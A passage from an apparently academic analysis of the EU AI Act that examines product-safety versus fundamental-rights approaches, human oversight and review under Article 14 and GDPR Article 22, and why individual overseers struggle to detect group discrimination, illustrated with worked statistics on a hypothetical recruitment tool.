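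Institutional path dependence is the tendency of institutions to keep working in the way they were set up to work. The Act relies on market surveillance authorities, many of which have experience with unsafe products but little with discrimination. In the 2024 national plans that Kaminski and Selbst cite, Finland planned to use ten existing market surveillance authorities, with its transport and communications agency as the contact point, and Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency. Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, which apply rights law every day. Member states can therefore avoid some of the problem by choosing authorities with experience in rights law, but the same rule may then protect applicants better in some countries than in others.

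### Remedies outside the Act

Under product law, an authority can recall a product after it has caused harm. Kaminski and Selbst argue that this implies harm is acceptable up to a point, whereas the question under EU fundamental rights law is typically whether someone has violated a right. They acknowledge the main reply to their criticism, which is that the Charter, the GDPR and other laws continue to apply, and that the legislators could choose a product-safety approach partly because people already had rights and remedies elsewhere. Equality law is the most important of these for the recruiter's applicants, and an employer that complies fully with Articles 14 and 26 can still lose a discrimination case.

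The reply is weaker where people must rely on the AI Act itself to enforce their rights. The Act lets them complain to a market surveillance authority and, in some cases, obtain an explanation of a decision. It gives them no right to sue the provider, and whether they can sue the authority depends on national law. Under the GDPR, people can take both companies and authorities to court, and national courts can refer questions of interpretation to the Court of Justice. The Court has used such cases to strengthen data protection. Kaminski and Selbst expect it to have fewer opportunities to do the same with the AI Act.

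Product-safety law usually has product liability law behind it, so that injured people can claim compensation. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but they overstate the gap when they say that the EU has no harmonised liability law to match the Act. The revised directive provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but according to its recitals, discrimination does not by itself give rise to liability. A patient harmed by the pump could therefore use the directive, while a rejected applicant would need equality law.

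### Whether balancing can use numbers

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) defends the risk-based approach on the ground that courts also balance interests. They interpret the Act as balancing in two steps. It first weighs the potential harm to rights against the system's purpose. For example, Article 5 prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons, because those purposes can justify the same interference. The Act then weighs the resulting risk against the burden that regulation would place on providers, deployers and authorities. The outcome is a ban, a set of requirements or no regulation.

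The Act's definition of risk does not explain how to combine probability and severity. The simplest method is to multiply the probability P of each harmful event E by its severity s and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Gasiola and colleagues consider this formula insufficient on its own, because a very severe violation gets a low score if it is rare enough. They argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first. Article 5 prohibits some practices regardless of how likely they are to cause harm. Annex III lists uses with severe effects, and a provider may show only afterwards that its particular system poses no significant risk. They add that if a system affects the core of a fundamental right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. This condition closely resembles the protection of a right's essence under Article 52(1) of the Charter.

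Severity is hard to express in numbers. The Commission said in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, on a scale from low to very high, and basing the order on how courts weigh rights against each other. They also note that courts sometimes use monetary amounts. In 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to a third country. But the court set this amount after finding a violation, and the Commission could not have paid it in advance for permission to transfer the data.

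A probability estimate depends heavily on which event the provider chooses to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ranking tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 500 because of her sex. The probability for a single application is 0.2%. An employer that receives 5,000 applications a year should expect ten such rejections, and if the cases are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. Both figures are correct, but a provider that wants to present its system as low-risk will prefer to report 0.2%.

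Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "risk hacking". They warn that a provider could also keep its estimate low by collecting little data. If it checks 100 decisions and finds no discrimination, it might report a probability of zero, even though the result is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, fifteen times the rate in the example. They therefore recommend that providers give estimates under several interpretations of probability.

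Their analysis answers the objection that numbers have no place in protecting rights, but it is less successful against the objection that providers should not decide. The legislator did most of the balancing they describe by choosing which uses to prohibit or regulate, but Article 9 leaves the provider to judge the residual risk. The legislator may also have decided too much in advance. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) takes up the argument that classifying systems by intended use may predetermine the balance between rights and other interests, with no flexibility when circumstances change. It proposes a separate balancing test for each application once the size of the risk has been estimated.

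### What a technical standard can settle

Harmonised standards could take some of this discretion away from providers by prescribing how to measure discrimination and what level is acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that standards should only help with the measuring. In their view, violations of rights depend too much on context for anyone to certify compliance through technical standards, and only a court can determine whether a violation has occurred.

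One reason is that fairness has several technical definitions, which can contradict each other. Gornet and Maxwell cite COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Critics accused it of penalising African-Americans on one measure of fairness, but it met another. Even a tool that makes no mistakes can have this problem. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs that require a certificate, which 50 of the men and 30 of the women have. The tool would select these 80 people. Its error rate would be zero for both sexes, but it would select 50% of the men and only 30% of the women. To select 40% of each, it would have to reject ten men with the certificate and accept ten women without it.

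A standard could require equal error rates or equal selection rates, but here a tool cannot achieve both without making mistakes. As in *Kalliri*, the legal question is whether the employer can justify requiring the certificate, which neither rate can show.

Even the way a standard combines results can hide a disadvantage to one group. Gornet and Maxwell describe measures of facial recognition that average error rates across groups. A system with an error rate of 1% for three groups and 9% for a fourth has an average of 3%, the same as a system with an error rate of 3% for every group.

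Gornet and Maxwell still see an important role for standards. A standard can define fairness measures, so that companies calculate them the same way, and describe how to organise risk management or an impact assessment. Authorities and courts could then use the results as evidence. However, a standard should not prescribe which definition of fairness applies to a given use, how to trade fairness against performance or how much unfairness is tolerable. A threshold would in effect permit some discrimination, and a company that met it could claim to be "fair enough" and stop improving.

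If standards leave out thresholds, the provider has to choose them itself until a court or an authority examines the system. Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if the harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. But the Commission is not a court, and Kaminski and Selbst think it has less incentive than the Court of Justice to reject weak standards over rights concerns.

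### The draft standard on risk management

The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its introduction bases it on "product-safety-focused risk management". This is the draft dated May 2026, which CEN and CENELEC submitted for public enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finalised a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry.

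The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it does not specify acceptable levels. Gornet and Maxwell also want standards to contain no such thresholds, but they would have regulators and judges decide what is acceptable. The draft leaves that decision to the provider, and its section on management responsibilities includes a policy for setting the criteria. Two providers of similar recruitment tools could therefore both follow the standard and accept different amounts of discrimination.

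Annex C deals with fundamental rights, and its headings include "Variation in fundamental rights protection" and "Establishing risk acceptability criteria for fundamental rights interferences". Courts use the term "interference" under the Charter, so the drafters evidently recognised that rights need some separate treatment. The free sample of the draft includes only the annex's headings, which do not show whether it follows the conditions in Article 52(1).

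Annex C is also only "informative", meaning it contains guidance but no requirements. If the final version keeps this status, a provider could ignore the annex and still conform to the standard. If the Commission then cites the standard, that provider would benefit from the presumption of conformity, and authorities would need a reason to examine the provider's criteria before they could rebut the presumption.

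### Consequences for oversight

If Gasiola and colleagues are right, human oversight can reduce risks to rights in much the same way as it reduces the risk of an overdose. Suppose the recruiter notices and corrects eight of the ten wrongful rejections a year. The provider could count this as an 80% reduction and argue that the remaining two are acceptable, given how serious they are and how useful the tool is. It would need evidence that recruiters really catch that many. It would also have to assess severity first, and if the system affected the core of a right, no catch rate would make the risk acceptable.

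If the critics are right, each of the two remaining rejections may violate a woman's rights, and the employer cannot defend them by pointing to the eight corrections. Correcting individual rankings is also not enough if the tool relies on a criterion that the employer cannot justify for the job. The overseer needs some knowledge of equality law to recognise such a criterion, and the authority to remove it for all applicants or stop using the tool. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers the "necessary" competence and authority, and on this view a recruiter who may only move individual applicants up the list does not have enough of either.

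## Human review as a protection for the person affected

If the ranking tool rejects an applicant, she may want a person to look at her application again and hear what she has to say. Article 14 of the AI Act does not entitle her to this, and a provider can comply with Article 14 without anyone speaking to an applicant. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, organisations owe human review to the person they are deciding about (Article 22 GDPR).

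### The right to human intervention

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The rule binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In recruitment, this is normally the employer.

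Although Article 22(1) is worded as a right, the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break it even if no applicant objects. Article 22(2) exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, accepted in its guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need to sift them automatically.

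Even when the exception for contracts or consent applies, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). According to the Court, a national law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights.

Suppose the tool deducts points for an 18-month gap in an applicant's career, and she spent that time in cancer treatment. If the employer rejected her automatically under one of the exceptions, she can explain the gap, ask for a person to reassess her application and argue that the gap should not count. The employer must consider this, but Article 22 does not require it to change the result.

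### Scores on which others rely

Many organisations buy scores from another company, so it can be unclear who made the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

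The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

The ruling does not turn every score into a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's account that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and almost always refused credit when it was low. A lender that often departs from the score would be a different case. The case also involved two separate controllers, so the ruling could apply to a company that scores job applicants on its own account and sells the results to employers. If the company only supplies software that the employer uses to process its applicants'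 data, the employer is usually the sole controller, and the outcome depends on how much the recruiter actually contributes to the decision.

In 2025 the Court clarified what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A controller that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests. *Credit reference agencies, consumer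 profiling and the GDPR* (2025) connects this right to information with Article 22(3), because people need to understand a decision before they can contest it.

National authorities have begun to apply these principles. In September 2025 the Austrian authority examined the case of a consumer whose online application to an energy supplier was confirmed and then rejected within about a minute. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved in the rejection. The authority applied Article 22 both to the credit agency KSV1870, whose score had been decisive, and to the supplier's own automated screening. In 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making and for giving people too little information about profiling, according to the EDPB's *Dutch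 DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate reform. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have resisted the change, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text in the Council appeared to drop it.

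### Individual review of passenger matches

The credit cases concern when people have a right to human review and what they must be told. The Court said more about the reviewer's work in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), its judgment on the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. Under this directive, airlines send passenger data to a unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases and pre-determined criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review each match individually, "by non-automated means", before they pass the data to the police or another authority.

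In 2018 and 2019, review showed that at least five out of six people the software had flagged were false positives. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the suitability of the system therefore depended essentially on how well the human review worked.

The Court required much more of this review than the presence of a person. Member states must set clear and precise rules to guide the reviewers. The unit must give reviewers objective criteria for checking each match and must document the reviews. An authority may not base a decision that significantly affects a passenger solely on the automated result, and where appropriate it must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work in order to decide whether to go to court.

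The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. One reason was that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. Another was that it might be impossible to find out why an opaque system had flagged someone, which would make the individual review pointless and could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy. The judgment interprets one directive on a particularly intrusive form of surveillance, so it does not ban machine learning in recruitment. Its second reason is still relevant to recruitment, because a recruiter who cannot find out why an applicant scored 71 has little basis for reviewing the score.

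The reviewers of passenger matches must also look for discriminatory results, but the Court relied as well on the unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority, who must monitor whether the automated processing discriminates. The officer has access to all the data the unit processes, including the criteria and databases. This division of work makes sense because a reviewer looking at one match can find out that the passenger merely shares a name with a suspect, but would need data on many passengers to find out whether the criteria flag one ethnic group too often.

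### What a reviewer contributes to fairness

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, draw three links between human oversight and fairness. Overseers can correct bias, which serves the right to non-discrimination. They also make accountability possible, because an AI system cannot be liable for a decision. And they can show empathy, which helps them notice circumstances the system does not consider. In one example, a manager makes allowances for an employee who misses deadlines after a bereavement, while a system that uses only performance figures would rate the employee lower.

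They conclude that the AI Act supports each link only partly. For bias, the problem is that the provider chooses the oversight measures but may know little about where a deployer will use the system and whom it will affect. The Act does not require them to cooperate on this before first use. It also does not guarantee overseers enough time to consider discrimination or individual circumstances.

The Act weakens accountability because its division of tasks may not match what each party knows and can do. Article 14 focuses on technical measures such as interfaces, so the burden may fall on the individual overseer, whom Corrêa and colleagues call "the last and weakest link". The Act also leaves less room for empathy because it relies on transparency without dealing with its side effects. People tend to take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and may then look less closely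 at the affected person's situation.

Some of these gaps are smaller than the article suggests. The support that deployers owe overseers under Article 26 could well include time. But the criticism of the division of tasks is convincing. Corrêa and colleagues suggest, for example, that an overseer could assess a case before seeing the system's output. An employer can arrange this only if the provider's software can hide the ranking until then.

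The three links also require different kinds of work. A recruiter who reviews one application can hear the applicant, weigh unusual facts such as the cancer treatment, and give reasons that they and the employer are accountable for. To do this, the recruiter mainly needs to know about that applicant and the job. Equal treatment of men and women also depends on what happens to all the other applicants, so a reviewer who handles every request well may still widen the gap between men and women.

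For example, suppose the tool wrongly rejects 100 men and 120 women (the numbers are invented). Of these, 30% of the men and 15% of the women ask for human review, and the reviewer corrects every mistake they see. The review helps 30 men and 18 women, but the tool's errors still exclude 70 men and 102 women. The difference between the groups has grown from 20 to 32, even though the reviewer decided all 48 cases correctly.

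Empathy can have a similar effect. A recruiter may more easily understand a career gap that resembles something in their own life, and so make more exceptions for some groups than for others. This supports using written criteria like those the Court required for passenger matches, though strict criteria leave less room for unusual facts.

### What the AI Act gives the affected person

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two special provisions. An employer may therefore owe a job applicant human intervention under the GDPR while using a tool that the provider designed for human oversight under the AI Act.

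The two duties bind different parties. Article 14 binds the provider, which normally has no contact with the applicant. The employer assigns the overseer, but the applicant cannot demand that the overseer review her case. The provider may have fully met its design duty even if the recruiter, who can override any ranking, never does so for a rejected applicant.

The Act gives applicants some information. Under Article 26(11), deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system from Annex III to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety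 or fundamental rights.

Article 86 fills an important gap because its right to an explanation also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR remains the main source for solely automated decisions. It does not cover critical infrastructure or AI in Annex I products, so a patient cannot use it to obtain an explanation of an insulin dose. Since the right depends on the system being classified as high-risk, applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

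Article 86 requires the employer to tell the applicant how the tool affected her rejection, but not to listen to her reply or review the decision. The explanation also covers only her own case. She may learn that a career gap lowered her score, but not that the same criterion lowered women's scores more than men's on average. Still, if she knows the criterion, she can ask for evidence of its effects in a discrimination case.

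Article 85 is more useful for challenging patterns across many cases. Anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been infringed can complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not the system has affected them. A trade union could therefore complain about a recruitment tool based on results from several employers. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the Act does not oblige it to decide an individual applicant's case. Complainants have a stronger position under the GDPR. When the data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she had the right to a full court review of that decision.

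### How human involvement can take a system out of the rules

An employer can avoid the prohibition in Article 22 GDPR by involving a person, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the Article 29 Working Party requires that this person have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and rejects a "token gesture". A recruiter who reviews 300 rejections in an hour has twelve seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read an application.

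The Working Party's guidelines even recommend that controllers consider adding human involvement so that the process is no longer fully automated. Applicants benefit because a person looks at their application before the employer decides, but they lose the right under Article 22(3) to obtain human intervention afterwards, express their view and contest the result. A recruiter can have full authority and read every file carefully without hearing from any applicant. The woman with the career gap may then be worse off than under a fully automated process that complied with Article 22, because nobody has to listen to her explanation.

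*SCHUFA* limits this way out where a separate company's score largely determines the result. Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment as requiring human involvement that is significant and capable of influencing the outcome. This fits the Court's reasoning, although the Court examined the effect of the score and did not set a test for the person at the bank. An authority could examine the effect of a ranking in recruitment by checking how often recruiters depart from it. A very low figure would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove that the review is a formality, because recruiters may agree with the ranking when the tool is good.

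According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities cooperate, has chosen automated recruitment decisions, including those made with AI tools, as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action.

The AI Act has a similar way out in Article 6(3). A system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. This can apply if the system is intended to do one of the following:

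- (a) perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that someone has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter;
- (c) detect patterns in earlier decisions or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment "without proper human review";
- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the Annex III areas, such as translating documents.

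In most of these cases a human does the substantive work before or after the system, which is a reason to treat the system as less dangerous. The law then relies on that human, but if the exemption applies, the Act does not regulate their competence, time or authority. The provider does not have to design the system for human oversight under Article 14, the deployer does not have to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26, and the person affected has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

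The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) therefore argues for a narrow reading. In *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), it warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes in the protection of fundamental rights. Article 6(3) is a particular concern because here too the provider judges its own system. The word "preparatory" in exemption (d) is also open to abuse. In *SCHUFA*, the Court refused to treat a score as a mere preparatory act when lenders drew strongly on it, since people would otherwise have lost their protection. By the same reasoning, exemption (d) would not cover an AI system whose output largely settles the human's decision.

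The exemptions never apply to systems that profile people, so the ranking tool and most credit scores remain high-risk. A market surveillance authority can also reclassify other systems under Article 80. But reading the exemptions too narrowly would require a company whose system only translates applications to meet requirements written for systems that select people.

The cases in between are harder. Suppose an employer uses AI to summarise each application in five lines, and a recruiter decides on the basis of the summaries. The provider might call this a preparatory task and argue that the system does not profile anyone because it gives no score. If an authority accepted this, Articles 14 and 86 would not apply. Article 22 GDPR would probably not apply either, since a recruiter with real authority makes the decision. Yet if a summary leaves out an applicant's reason for her career gap,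 the recruiter will not know there was a reason to consider. On a narrow reading of Article 6(3), the system would be high-risk, because what the summaries include can materially influence whom the recruiter invites.

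## Which harms an overseer can see in individual cases

A recruiter who reads one application can find out that the ranking tool overlooked a degree, but not that it shortlists women less often than men. In the terms Corrêa and colleagues use, a system has individual fairness if it makes similar predictions for people with the same attributes, and group fairness if demographic groups receive proportionally similar outcomes. The recruiter can check individual fairness by comparing two almost identical applications, but checking group fairness requires counting outcomes for each group.

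### Harms sorted by the evidence they require

What an overseer can do about a harm depends largely on what someone would have to look at to notice it.

| Harm | Evidence needed to notice it | Annex III example | Can an overseer detect it? | Can an overseer prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible malfunction | The output or the system's behaviour | A safety component in a gas network sets a pressure far outside the permitted range | Yes | Yes, if there is time to react and a safe way to stop |
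| Wrong output about one person that facts can disprove | A document, a photograph or the person's own answer | A benefits system credits an applicant with someone else's income | Yes, if they check | Yes, before the decision takes effect |
| Wrong prediction about one person | The person's later conduct, which may never become known | A credit score predicts that a reliable borrower will default | No, not when deciding | Sometimes, without knowing in which cases |
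| Group disparity | Results for many people, sorted by group | A recruitment tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women | Not from single cases, though a suspect reason may be visible | Not by correcting single outputs |
| Cumulative effect | Records from many deployers or many years, and information about people who stayed away | Police use of facial recognition gradually deters people from demonstrations | No | No |

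Overseeing the gas network is much like overseeing the insulin pump, because an operator who sees a pressure outside the permitted range can switch to manual control. Systems that assess people can fail just as visibly. If a software update makes the ranking tool score every applicant zero, the recruiter will notice at once.

An error about one person is harder to spot, because the output may look normal. To catch a wrong income figure, an official has to compare it with a payslip or ask the applicant. AESIA gives the example of a system that predicts social exclusion to allocate aid to families, and recommends that the interface show staff how consistent its predictions are for similar families. An official who sees very different results for two similar families then has a reason to look for a mistake. But a consistent system can still discriminate. If it underestimates the needs of every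 single-parent family by the same amount, similar families will get similar results.

An overseer reviewing a prediction may have no fact to check it against. Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants because each has a 30% probability of default, and that this figure is accurate. About seventy of them would have repaid. Nothing in the files shows which ones, and because none of them gets a loan, nobody finds out later. The bank does learn when a borrower it accepted defaults, so its loan officers get feedback on only one type of mistake. They can prevent some wrongful refusals by checking that the score rests on correct data and by approving some borderline applicants, but they will not know which ones they prevented. In court proceedings, another Annex III area, there is no independent standard for checking the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*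 that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure.

Cumulative effects can arise even if every output is correct. A police officer can confirm that a camera has identified the right suspect at a demonstration. The officer does not see the people who stayed at home because of the camera, and the system produces no output about them. An applicant with a career gap may apply to twenty employers that all use the same tool and be rejected by all of them, but each recruiter sees only one rejection.

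EU law recognises deterrence as a harm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, cite *Feryn* (2008), in which a Belgian employer had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice did not require proof that the employer had rejected anyone, because the announcement was likely to discourage people from applying. An employer that uses a biased ranking tool makes no such announcement, and may not know that the tool is biased.

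### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) deals with a harm to rights that overseers can check case by case. Suppose national law allows a football stadium to compare the faces of arriving spectators with photographs of people under a stadium ban. If the system reports a match, a steward can compare the two faces. According to the text on the European Commission's website, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

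According to Recital 73, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The two people who verify a match may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. It is important that they check separately. If each steward catches 90% of false matches and they work independently, only 1% get past both, but if the second simply trusts the first, 10% do. Requiring both to confirm a match also lets more banned spectators into the stadium. If each steward mistakenly rejects 5% of correct matches, the two together will let through almost 10% of the banned spectators whom the system recognised.

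The rule covers only remote biometric identification, in which a system searches a database to establish who someone is. It does not cover systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be, such as a face scanner at an office door. It also does not cover emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, although point 1 of Annex III also lists both.

The two-person rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. A false match can have its worst consequences in these areas, such as an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rest of Article 14 still applies, and under Article 26(10) the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a facial recognition search of recorded footage.

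Even where two people check every match, they will not discover that the system has a higher error rate for one group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 white spectators and 5 in 10,000 Black spectators. Over a season, the stadium admits 200,000 white and 20,000 Black spectators who are not on the list. The stewards therefore see about 20 false matches of white people and 10 of Black people, so the system seems to them to make more mistakes with white spectators. To compare the error rates, they would need to know how many people of each group walked past the cameras without a match.

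The check still greatly reduces the harm. If the stewards miss only 1% of false matches, the risk of a wrongful refusal falls from 500 to 5 per million for Black spectators and from 100 to 1 per million for white spectators. The difference between the groups shrinks from 400 to 4 per million, but Black spectators still face five times the risk. These figures assume that the stewards are equally good at spotting false matches for both groups. If each steward catches only 70% of the false matches of Black spectators, the risk for that group is 45 per million.

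### A gap of six percentage points

A recruiter cannot confirm a ranking by comparing two photographs. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. Out of 20 men and 20 women, it will shortlist 6 men and 4.8 women on average, a gap of 1.2 people. The actual gap varies by chance from one group of applicants to the next. Its standard deviation, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

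SD = √[n·p₁(1 − p₁) + n·p₂(1 − p₂)] = √(20 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.24 × 0.76) ≈ 2.8

Here n is the number of applicants of each sex, p₁ is the shortlisting rate for men and p₂ is the rate for women. The formula assumes that applicants' results are independent. The variation is more than twice as large as the gap. The tool shortlists more men than women in about 60% of such groups, but a fair tool that shortlists 27% of each sex would also do so about 43% of the time, so a recruiter who sees more men on a shortlist has very little evidence that the tool is unfair.

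Larger numbers help because the gap grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The number of applicants needed from each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value z₁ sets the rate of false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a test will report a gap in one out of twenty samples when there is none, and z₁ is 1.96. The value z₂ sets the power of the test, which is the probability that it finds a gap that really exists. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With the rates in the example:

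n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.06² ≈ 855

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 859, so the employer needs about 860 men and 860 women. With 20 applicants of each sex per vacancy, that means 43 vacancies. A recruiter who fills ten vacancies a year would have to keep a tally for more than four years. Even then, the test would miss one real gap in five.

The number of applicants needed to detect a gap depends heavily on its size. If the tool shortlisted 30% of men and only 10% of women, about 60 applicants of each sex would be enough, and an attentive recruiter might well become suspicious after a few vacancies. If it shortlisted 27% of women and still 30% of men, the employer would need about 3,550 of each. A recruiter can thus notice a large disadvantage, but a smaller one can affect hundreds of women before anyone could distinguish it from chance.

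### Why recruiters see even less in practice

The calculation assumes that one person sees all the results and knows each applicant's sex, but employers usually divide the work. If ten recruiters share 860 men and 860 women equally, each handles 86 of each sex. The expected gap in each caseload is about 5 people, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a single recruiter can't reliably distinguish it from chance. Across all ten caseloads, the expected gap is about 52 people and the standard deviation about 18, so the gap becomes clear when someone combines the results.

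Many overseers also see only the applicants whom the tool has selected. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* describes the Commission's example of a manager who signs off on the final hire after a tool has ranked the applications. The Commission uses the example to show that the tool remains high-risk, but such a manager may also never see the lowest-ranked applicants. A shortlist of 30 men and 24 women could come from the biased tool choosing among 100 men and 100 women, or from a fair tool choosing among 100 men and 80 women.

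Employers can often guess an applicant's sex from a first name, but they rarely record ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation, and data protection law restricts collecting such data. How people in France can obtain evidence of racial or ethnic discrimination under the GDPR is a complicated question, and Sophie Latraverse, an expert in French non-discrimination law, devotes an article to it in the *European equality law review* (2025).

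The tool can put women at a disadvantage even without data on applicants' sex, by using proxies that correlate with it, such as part-time work or an interrupted career. The recruiter then sees a reason like "limited recent experience", which sounds relevant to the job. Wachter and colleagues contrast this with human prejudice, which victims can often recognise from a remark or a hostile manner. An algorithm gives no comparable signal, and it may also sort people into categories that do not resemble any protected group.

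A provider could try to help recruiters by giving them a simple threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss one that requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer invites three out of ten women and four out of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the result counts as unfair, although the difference is one person. The tool in the recruitment example has a ratio of exactly 80% and would pass, even if it had rejected thousands of women. The threshold resembles the "four-fifths rule" in US anti-discrimination guidance, but *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance also stresses the need for further statistical analysis. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an overseer who has to protect fundamental rights must follow EU non-discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold.

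### How claimants prove indirect discrimination

EU law contains no such number. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Villar Láiz* (2019) shows how indirect discrimination is proved. Violeta Villar Láiz had worked part-time for much of her career. The Spanish authorities set her pension at 53% of a basic amount. She argued for 80.04%, the figure they would have used if her part-time years had counted in full. The rule was the same for men and women, so the question was whether it discriminated indirectly.

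The Court said the best method is to compare proportions within each sex. The number of women affected is not enough, because it also depends on how many women have jobs. In early 2017, 24.38% of female employees in Spain worked part-time, but only 7.37% of male employees did. Part-timers who worked at least two-thirds of normal hours lost nothing under the rule, so the Spanish court had to base the comparison on those who worked less.

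The national court must then decide whether the statistics are valid. They must not reflect "purely fortuitous or short-term phenomena" and must appear significant. According to a headnote on Lexploria, a legal research service, they must also "cover enough individuals". These conditions are a verbal version of the sample-size formula, and a tally of 20 men and 20 women would hardly meet them. But a claimant can establish indirect discrimination without statistics.

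Spain defended the rule by arguing that people who contribute less should receive less. The Court replied that the basic amount was already lower for part-time workers because it depended on their wages, so the extra reduction went further than necessary.

How large the difference must be remains open. Wachter and colleagues collect phrases the Court has used, including "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women". In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), for example, courts disagreed about a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. According to the record on BAILII, a database of British and Irish judgments, one English court found that the women's share was not "considerably smaller", but the Court of Appeal allowed the women's claim under the Equal Treatment Directive. The Court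 of Justice doubted that the 1985 figures were enough, but said that a smaller difference could suffice if it persisted over a long period. According to its press release (Court of Justice, 1999), it left the national court to assess the size and duration of the difference. The House of Lords eventually found by a majority that the difference was large enough, but accepted the government's justification.

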